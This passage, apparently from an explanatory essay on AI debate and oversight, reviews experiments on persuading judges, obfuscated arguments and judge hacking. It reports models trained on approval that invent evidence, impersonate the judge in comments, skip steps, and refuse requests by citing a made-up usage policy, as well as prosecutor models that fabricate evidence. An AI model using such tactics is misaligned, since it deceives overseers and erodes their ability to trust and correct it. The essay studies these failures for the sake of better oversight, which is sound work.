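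Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Hearing from a second proposer, who defended its own solution without criticising the first, had no clear effect on one judge's score and lowered another's, so the benefit came from the criticism rather than from more argument. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as large as the debaters on the programming problems, debate's lead over consultancy dropped from 14 points to about 3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

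| Task | Judges | Hidden from the judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | People | The story, except for quotations | 88% right with debate, 78% with a consultant, 60% unaided |
| Science-fiction stories | AI models | The story, except for quotations | 76% with debate, 54% with a consultant, 48% unaided |
| Questions about articles | AI models | The article, except for quotations | Debate beat consultancy, and beat unaided answers for all but the weakest judge |
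| Mathematics, logic, science and other questions | AI models | Nothing | Debate beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over unaided answers |
| Claims about COVID-19 | People | The advisers' sources, except for what they cited | 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant |
| Science and technology | People | Nothing | 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant |
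| Science and technology | AI models not told what to believe | Nothing | Anything from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 25 with debate |
| Programming and logic puzzles | AI models | Nothing | A critic helped in three of five combinations of models |

### A second AI for the test accounts

Suppose the company assigns a second AI system to argue that "test accounts" means only the labelled ones. In these experiments, persuasiveness was the most reliable guide to the truth when the advocates had evidence they couldn't fake. In this case, that evidence would be records the manager can open herself. If the second system reports that one of the dormant accounts paid an invoice in March, she can look at the invoice. A single genuine customer refutes the claim that the dormant accounts are all tests, so she doesn't have to evaluate the rest of the first memo to reject that claim. If the two systems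 only exchange assertions about what dormant accounts usually are, she can again only compare how well they write.

The opponent also has to be better than she is at answering the question in dispute. It will be better at answering questions about the accounts if it has the same access to the database as the first agent. But it probably won't understand the purpose of the instruction better than she does, because she wrote it and is likely to remember what she meant. It might still find a message from last month in which she told staff to leave unlabelled accounts alone.

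The manager then has to check the objection. If she has thirty memos to approve, she may treat it as one more opinion and side with whichever system sounds more confident, as the judges in the unsuccessful combinations seem to have done. She can check it quickly if the critic names a particular account and record. One critique supplied nearly all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, so the company could attach a short objection to each memo and skip the rest of the debate.

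Checking can help even without an opponent, if the manager chooses what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who reviews one AI's claim through small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI responds. Suppose 10 of the 50 dormant accounts belong to customers. If the manager picks five at random and looks them up, she has a 69% chance of finding at least one customer. An opponent that has searched all 50 should do better, but the random check doesn't depend on an opponent's skill or honesty.

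The company also has to decide whether the second system must object. If it has to argue for the narrow reading every time, only the content of its objection is evidence, not the fact that it objects. Irving and colleagues wanted both agents to be free to choose their answers, even the same one, so that neither had to mislead the judge. A critic with that freedom can concede that the dormant accounts are tests. But its agreement is evidence only if it would have been less likely to agree with a wrong reading, which is Goldman's point about second experts. When Elasky and colleagues' critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed wrong solutions rather than inventing faults in right ones. The manager should therefore give more weight to a specific objection than to agreement, especially if the critic is a copy of the agent that wrote the memo.

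Most of these experiments also gave the judge two answers and guaranteed that one was right, but the manager has no such guarantee. Perhaps 45 of the dormant accounts are tests and five are not. Both readings would then lead to mistakes, and two advocates arguing to win would have little reason to mention the option in between. She can still choose that option herself by approving only the accounts that the company's testing tool created.

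Finally, the question has to have a definite answer. Elasky and colleagues describe a programming task whose instructions asked for a series with one entry per day, including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January, that makes ten entries, and both debaters' programs produced ten. The judge accepted them, but the official test required nine. In earlier debates on the same collection of tasks, judges had accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw the solution without a debate. The researchers blame faulty instructions and tests, and they later found problems in more than half of the 1,140 tasks. The instruction "Clear out the test accounts" may be faulty in a similar way. If the manager never thought about unlabelled accounts when she wrote it, two honest systems could defend opposite readings without either telling a lie that the other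 could refute.

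## When does a debate reward the better arguer and not the truth?

Debate finds the right answer only if the honest debater can show where a false argument goes wrong and the judge can recognise the flaw. A dishonest debater can win by preventing either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the judge's part by rewriting one side's speeches in AI debates to exploit common weaknesses in human reasoning. People's verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, although it was wrong as often as it was right.

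### Rewritten detective stories

The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had thought guilty. Both debaters could interpret the facts freely but couldn't invent any. Each gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. The 369 participants each read one debate, without seeing the story, and earned a small bonus if they picked the culprit.

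The researchers used four techniques. In anchoring, the debater kept returning to the facts in its opening account, because people tend to stick with what they hear first. In the second, it used logical fallacies such as false dilemmas, and in the third, legal and forensic jargon that added no substance. In the last, it gave longer speeches with one more supporting reason.

When Liu and colleagues rewrote the first speaker's speeches, 67% of people sided with that speaker, compared with 50% when they rewrote the second speaker's. The 8.6-point shift is half of that gap (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people saw each technique.

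The researchers also had six AI models judge every rewritten debate in advance, and kept only those where at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The result therefore describes tricks that had already worked on a model, not typical rhetoric. It is still relevant to oversight, because an AI debater that drafts many versions of a speech and submits the most persuasive one would make a similar selection.

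A more serious limitation is that the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never pointed out the false dilemma or the empty jargon. Debate is supposed to work through such replies, and a real opponent might have reduced the effect.

The participants also had little idea who was guilty. Only about half of them picked the culprit, no better than guessing, whether or not the researchers had rewritten the debate. Like the students who were unsure about the canoe, they had little to test an argument against. A judge who understood the case better might be harder to persuade.

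Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* found the opposite bias, in favour of the second debater, when the debaters spoke in turn.

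### Does it help to notice the trick?

An overseer may not be able to protect herself by watching for manipulation, because most people couldn't tell a rewritten debate from an untouched one. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed biased arguing, compared with 49% of those who had read an untouched one.

Some participants also explained their verdicts in writing. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 13 mentioned a bias, and eight of them (62%) still chose the rewritten side. Among the 162 people who mentioned no problem with the arguments, 64% chose it. Thirteen people are too few to rule out that noticing a bias helps.

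A larger group did seem to resist. In a questionnaire, 88 people correctly named the rewritten side, and 48% of them had sided with it, compared with 63% of everyone else. But they answered after giving their verdicts, and may have called a side biased because they had rejected it. Distrusting a speech because of its style is also a mistake when the speaker is right, and this group was no better at finding the culprit, with 52% right compared with 51% of everyone else.

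Only nine people looked for contradictions in the story or testimony, but they did best. All nine picked the culprit, and of the eight who had read a rewritten debate, only two agreed with the rewritten side. However, all nine had read the easiest story, on which 72% of the people who explained their verdicts were right. At that rate, nine people would all be right by chance about one time in twenty.

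People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 46% for the others. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. This fits the finding from the science-fiction stories that checkable quotations were more useful than arguments, although most of the people who relied on physical evidence had read one of the two easier stories. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect them from the rewriting. When one side had been rewritten, 69% of them chose it.

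People's confidence didn't indicate whether they were right, either. Fewer than half of those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right. Confident verdicts had been more reliable than others in the debates studied by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, but an overseer can't assume that this will hold whenever she hears two sides.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a judge who is immune to rhetoric needs the honest debater to show her the flaw in a dishonest argument. In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, Bob could do this because he always knew which half of Alice's answer was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that the honest debater often could not, because a dishonest debater could make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this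 the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large, different primes. Proving that a number is prime only requires ruling out factors up to its square root. Alice divides the numbers up to that point into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, which is true for nine of them.

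Bob runs a quick standard test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. He now knows that at least one of Alice's ten claims is false. To find a false one, he would have to factor the number, which no publicly known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A widely used form of encryption depends on this difficulty.

Bob has to challenge one of the claims, so he guesses. Nine times out of ten he picks a true one, and Alice can defend it at every later step. If he picks the false one, she splits the range it covers into ten and he has to guess again, so his chance of guessing correctly through three splits is one in a thousand. The judge sees Bob challenge claim after claim without finding anything wrong, and Alice wins.

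The judge can't solve this by taking Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. He could show her the test instead, but if she doesn't understand why it works, she still has to take his word for it.

An earlier protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step, so that a person can check any of them. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument short enough for an AI to check may be far too long to write out in a form that people can check. Recursive debate was meant to avoid writing out the whole argument by having the debaters keep splitting a claim and pursue only one part at a time.

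The agent that proposes deleting the test accounts could create the same difficulty without intending to. Suppose its memo gives a separate argument, based on log-in patterns, that each of the 50 dormant accounts is a test. The opposing system finds in the company's bank records that at least one dormant customer paid in March, but not which account the payment was for. It can tell the manager that the memo contains an error, but not where. If she opens a few accounts at random and they all look like tests, the memo will seem sound.

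### Estimating instead of refuting

The manager should count the uncertainty against the deletion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns that idea into rules under which Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

Alice, the prover, states her answer, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely it is to be true. Alice then splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice chooses one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with that part until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

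Alice scores points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she scores more for bigger errors. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. The game is zero-sum. In the last round, the person's judgment determines how far off Bob was. In earlier rounds, Bob's next set of estimates determines this, so Alice scores by exposing contradictions between one set and the next. Later rounds are worth more, which lets an honest Alice recover if Bob misstates his estimates early on.

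In the prime-number example, Bob says the number is almost certainly not prime. He guesses that just one of the ten ranges contains a factor and treats each range as equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true, which leaves her no contradiction to expose. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably choose a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob's 90% is only ten points too low. If she splits that range into ten again, his estimate for each new part is 99%, which is only one point too low. Alice scores almost nothing, but she would have won under the old rules.

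Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this for any false argument, on average over the questions debated, if he has somewhat more computing power than Alice. He keeps correcting his estimates for errors that Alice could detect, until she can't tell the estimates from the truth. Each split must have only a few parts, because every additional part multiplies the work the theorem allows Bob by about eight. The theorem gives no protection if the opponent is much weaker than the interpreter.

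An honest Alice needs two further things. She must be able to answer every question that her splitting of the claim produces. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the following holds whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

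Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice argues that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. At worst, a 25% chance of error in each favourable study could overturn the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right is more fragile. If exactly one step is always wrong but nobody knows which, each step has only a 10% chance of error, yet the conclusion fails every time, so ρ is 10.

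Ruling out factors range by range is fragile in this way, even when the number is prime. The protocol can't distinguish the honest version from the dishonest one, so it rejects both, and an honest Alice has to find a more stable argument. If she can't, the judge misses a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one. An overseer who fears false positives should usually prefer that mistake. But an interpreter could then fail to win approval for a correct reading that depends on a dozen inferences in a row.

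The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem describes idealised debaters and assumes that the person's judgments in the last round are right.

### Judges who make the same mistake

That last assumption can fail even if the judge is usually right. Alice chooses how to split the claim and which part to pursue, so she may be able to steer the debate towards the few questions the judge gets wrong. A judge who answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly could be wrong about every question a skilled debater brings to her.

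Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Carro and colleagues credit *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), with showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. By their account, Voudouris and his co-authors therefore argue for measuring how a judge does on the worst questions a debater can reach, not her average accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an example from training, in which a model learned to write that the judge was already convinced.

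*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. It discusses strengthening the protocol, including when to consult people, how to train them and whether to use counterarguments, but presents this as likely to solve only part of the problem.

Letting the judge check a few facts may not solve it either. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates before a mid-sized AI judge that couldn't check anything. It won about 9% when the judge could ask for one or two facts to be verified, 5.3% with five checks, and none with twenty, though the last figure comes from only 39 debates. A smaller judge model also did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. Perhaps a judge that confirms one true detail becomes too willing to believe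 the rest. A manager who opens one account from the agent's memo and finds that it is a test account could likewise trust the rest of the memo too readily.

Voudouris and his co-authors propose juries of different kinds of judges as a remedy. Whether a jury helps depends on how its members' errors are related. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows. If the same 30% of questions fool every judge, a jury of any size is still right only 70% of the time, and a debater who can steer the debate towards those questions wins every time.

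| Judges voting | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 7 | 87% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 70% |

A mixed jury falls between these extremes. Suppose a trick always fools some of a jury's seven judges, and the others are each right 90% of the time, independently. If the trick fools two judges, the majority is right 92% of the time. If it fools three, the other four must all be right, which happens 66% of the time. If it fools four, the majority is always wrong. So diversity helps only when most of the judges don't share the weakness the debater is exploiting.

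The detective stories show how a larger jury can be less accurate than a smaller one. Among people who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about the easiest story and only 29% about the hardest. If seven people like these voted, the majority would be right about 90% of the time on the easiest story but only about 11% of the time on the hardest. A demographically diverse jury can also share the same errors. The participants came from 35 countries and ranged in age from 18 to 73, but most of them made the same mistake about the hardest story.

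Carro and colleagues tested juries of AI judges and instructed many of them to hold a mistaken belief. When all the judges were the same model, majority voting preserved the majority's mistake, and increasing the jury from three judges to seven didn't reliably help. Letting seven judges discuss the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the jury had a mix of models and assigned personas. Discussion among seven copies of one model lowered accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop may be due to chance.

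Outnumbered judges can also give up a correct view. In the seven-judge juries made up of one model, minority judges changed their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% when they were wrong. In the mixed juries, they changed correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). But the mixed juries varied in both models and personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed AI juries. Voting added little among their human judges, whose majority verdicts after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for individual verdicts.

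### Debaters of unequal skill

Most debate experiments use two copies of the same model, so neither side is the better arguer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measured what happens when one side argues better. Four AI models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeals that had split the court, and 20 versions of AI judges then decided between arguments from two different models.

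The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if only the merits of the case mattered. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The stronger advocates' advantage seems to have come mostly from how they argued, not from which points they had thought of. To test whether the weaker advocates lost because they missed good points, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. For most of the larger judge models, this changed the stronger advocates' average win rate by less than three percentage points.

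These cases have no agreed right answer, so a win for the stronger advocate isn't necessarily a mistake. When a question does have a right answer, unequal skill limits a judge's accuracy just as a single persuasive consultant does. An advocate that has the right side half the time but wins more than half its debates must win some when it is wrong. If the stronger debater wins 58% of the time, the judge can be right at most 92% of the time. That limit falls to 79% if the debater wins 71% of the time, and to 60% if it wins 90%. When one debater is much stronger, a debate therefore protects the judge little better than hearing one advocate.

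A company could easily create such a mismatch by having its best model interpret instructions and a cheaper one raise objections. Two copies of the best model would be evenly matched, but they are more likely to misread "test accounts" in the same way, and then neither would point out the mistake to the manager.

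## What happens when the AI is trained to win the overseer's approval?

The overseer's approval becomes a weaker sign that a reading is right, because training reinforces anything that wins approval, including arguments that exploit her mistakes. Most of the advocates in experiments so far were never trained on the verdicts of the people or models who judged them. A company with an interpreter might well train it this way. Each time the manager approves or rejects a memo, she adds to a record of what persuades her, and developers often train models on such records.

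The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, developers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings and use its predictions as the scores.

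### What a reward for approval favours

An agent's approval rate depends on how often it is right and on how often it persuades in each case:

approval = P(right) × P(persuaded | right) + P(wrong) × P(persuaded | wrong)

Suppose the agent's readings are right half the time, and the manager accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. She then approves 55% of its memos. If training made the agent right every time but no better at arguing, she would approve 80%. If training instead left it right half the time but taught it to argue well enough that she accepted 95% of its right readings and 90% of its wrong ones, she would approve 92.5%. A reward for approval favours the second agent, even though her approval is almost no evidence that its readings are right. An agent that was always right and argued equally well would win approval 95% of the time, so the outcome depends partly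 on whether accuracy or persuasiveness is easier to learn.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a case where persuasion was much easier. A small language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou kept its accuracy low by having it answer without reasoning at length. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training, but its acceptance of wrong ones rose from 65% to 91%. The likelihood ratio (the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones) therefore fell from about 1.5 to less than 1.1.

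Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so training can inflate approval less when the interpreter is already reliable. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time before training, and training produced a gap of only about 9 points between approval and accuracy.

### The evidence from human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training misleads people. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the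 two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, giving them the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
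|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the AI was trained on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so the errors weren't due to carelessness.

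The trained reading model defended wrong answers by picking out passages that seemed to support them or by making up evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The untrained model had also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Training removed those warning signs. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

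Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems. On the reading task, the reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't check an answer. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to make its answers convincing.

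Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general preferences, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They then shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping their other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result must therefore have come partly from the older model or its prompts, not only from the missing text.

 

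Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' information was limited on purpose, because real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

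The human results still hold for these particular models, since evaluators did accept more of their wrong answers after training. The manager resembles the flawed reward model in that she scores a memo without having searched the database herself. But her agent has searched it, so it could learn to give correct answers as well as convincing ones. The corrected run gave the full text to both sides, so it can't show what happens when only the model being trained has it.

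### Training against a fixed judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* avoids these problems because the model and its judge both see the whole question. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. A Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

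With no critic, the reward kept rising. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts steadily lost their connection to correctness. The researchers measured that connection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge accepts all the right solutions and no others. Its numerator is:

accepted right × rejected wrong − accepted wrong × rejected right

If the judge accepts a share *a* of R right solutions and a share *b* of W wrong ones, this equals R × W × (*a* − *b*). The coefficient is therefore zero when the truth advantage is zero, which is also when the likelihood ratio is 1.

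The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had retrained the judge, so this happened because the model had learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny.

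Tricks of this kind may also carry over easily to new questions. Rewards differed much less between familiar and unfamiliar problems when they came from the judge than when they came from a program that checked the answers. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a phrase that wins approval for deleting test accounts might also work in a memo about refunds.

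### Does a better judge prevent it?

The DeepMind team holds that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that it also occurs when the judge is stronger. Wang trained two very small models on school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than four points. The results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, show how much the judge mattered:

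| Size of judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

When Wang rewarded this model for correct answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32%, so training alone doesn't explain the large drop under the weakest judge. Across the 12 combinations, judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. But even the largest of these three judges accepted some plain mistakes. One solution it accepted had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

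Training against a more careful judge can also teach a model to deceive more effectively. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from small judges, then had a much larger model grade the results. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models did well with them but not with the larger model. When the small judges reasoned first, the trained models did well with the larger model too, but one of them did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that declared its refusal appropriate.

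The trick also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which judged a public test of creative writing. In that test, the trained model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, despite being fairly small. An interpreter of rules could learn to do something similar. The test-accounts agent might cite a data-retention policy that requires the company to delete dormant accounts, then certify that its reading complies. The manager could catch this by asking to see the policy, but not by judging the quality of the memo's argument from it.

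### Training a critic as well

As a remedy, the DeepMind team trained the same model to play both the solver and an opposing critic. The judge read a short critique before voting on each solution. The critic's reward was the share of votes the solver lost, so it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even if the solution was correct.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
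| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Direct check of the answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and a direct check. The two-point gain is modest and comes from only three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers attach more importance to what happened after the peak: with a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to track correctness for much longer, and accuracy held steady instead of declining. This matters most when nobody can check the answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

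The result depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. According to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy also collapsed. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

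The critic's standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but the reward eventually overrode those instructions, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win.

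The critic's arguments were often poor. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. In a separate experiment, a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so. It improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, evidently because persuading this judge was harder than identifying the correct verdict.

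Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way, with more worrying results. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. A solver can improve even while the verdicts get worse, because training compares its attempts with one another. If the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it misjudges most of the right ones but still accepts them twice as often as wrong ones, so training still favors right solutions.

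The DeepMind team attributes the difference to the starting point. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve and their judge could already assess well. They limited the model's reasoning, which the DeepMind team thinks they did to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so inventing some may be its best way to win votes. But the DeepMind team's own critic, which worked on harder problems, also exploited the judge when it had no word limit. The word limit may therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

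After training, the DeepMind team keeps only the solver's first answer, so users never see the critic's bluffs. A manager who reads an objection alongside each memo would see those bluffs. Believing a false objection would only leave her with some clutter, but if false objections become common, she may start to ignore true ones.

### Using an overseer's decisions as training data

If a company gives weight to persuasive memos and then trains its agent on the manager's decisions, the training changes how well those decisions indicate that a reading is correct. If she accepted 30% of wrong readings before training, she may accept a different share afterwards. The company would have to measure that share again after each round of training, using cases with known answers that it keeps out of the training data. A rising approval rate can't replace that measurement, since approval rose in these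 experiments whether or not accuracy did.

The problem remains even without reinforcement learning if the company chooses among versions of the agent by approval rate. Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive just by selecting the arguments most likely to win, and the judges became less accurate.

A more sceptical overseer could make matters worse. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor was given a fixed list of evidence and rewarded according to how much it raised an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. By the end of training, it made up evidence in 73% of cases when the juror started out neutral, and in nearly all cases when the juror's initial belief in guilt was 10%. With the more sceptical juror, the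 number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to supply better evidence when the court demanded more certainty, but he couldn't invent evidence. An overseer who demands more proof needs a way to confirm the proof is real. Asking the agent may not help, because the trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising that their own inventions were false.

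Honest strategies such as logical argument also persuaded the juror, but the reward didn't favour them over dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness by combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for misleading ones. A few honest examples to learn from also helped. The company could penalise any factual claim in a memo that its records don't support. Misleading claims about what "test accounts" means would be harder to penalise, because no record lists the acceptable meanings.

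The manager can protect her judgment by deciding what the instruction requires before she opens the memo. When Zhou told a judge to work out the answer while checking a proposed one, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, compared with about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Committing first worked because the judge could solve most of the problems. The manager can probably work out the purpose of her instruction herself, but not the answers to questions about particular accounts.

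For those questions, the company could train only on decisions she has confirmed in the records. She should also vary which records she opens, because an agent could learn which accounts she tends to check, just as Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass the kind of tests its evaluators usually ran.

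## Does the meaning of an instruction give argument something to track?

If whoever wrote an instruction had something definite in mind, an argument about its meaning can be right or wrong. If nobody had thought about the situation before it arose, there may be no earlier fact for the argument to get right. Without such a fact, no reading is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio has nothing to measure. Most experiments on AI persuasion and debate avoid this difficulty by asking questions with known answers.

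### When the overseer wrote the instruction

Suppose the manager who wrote "clear out the test accounts before Friday's demo" remembers that she meant only the accounts labelled as tests. Her intention then settles which reading is correct, as the answer key does in an experiment. She is also the judge, and she remembers what she meant while the agent has to guess. In the debates about science-fiction stories, by contrast, the AI advocates had the story and the judges didn't.

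The persuasion test is roundabout here, because the agent could ask, "Did you mean the unlabelled accounts too?", and she could answer in a few seconds. A long argument about what she meant is most useful when she can't be reached, but then she can't review it.

Her advantage has limits. She may have meant "the accounts we created for testing" and assumed that her staff had labelled all of them. She had two descriptions in mind that she thought covered the same accounts, and the agent has discovered that they don't. She may not be able to tell from memory which description should apply. She is also the only witness to her intention, so if a well-written memo convinces her that she meant the wider deletion all along, nobody else can show that she accepted a wrong reading.

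### When somebody else wrote the rule

Now suppose a security officer wrote a policy telling staff to "delete test accounts after 30 days" and then left the company. The manager has to decide whether the agent is applying the policy correctly. She has no memory of what the officer meant, and the agent can search the officer's old messages faster than she can.

The policy may still have a correct reading, but people disagree about what would make it correct. It could be what the officer intended, what staff would ordinarily take the words to mean, or what would best serve the policy's purpose. Perhaps the officer meant every account without a paying customer, while most staff would think only of labelled accounts. An argument for the wider reading could then be sound by the first standard and wrong by the second. The manager has to choose a standard before she can judge the argument. If the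 memo's first paragraph already assumes one, much of the dispute may be settled before she notices that she had a choice.

### When nobody foresaw the situation

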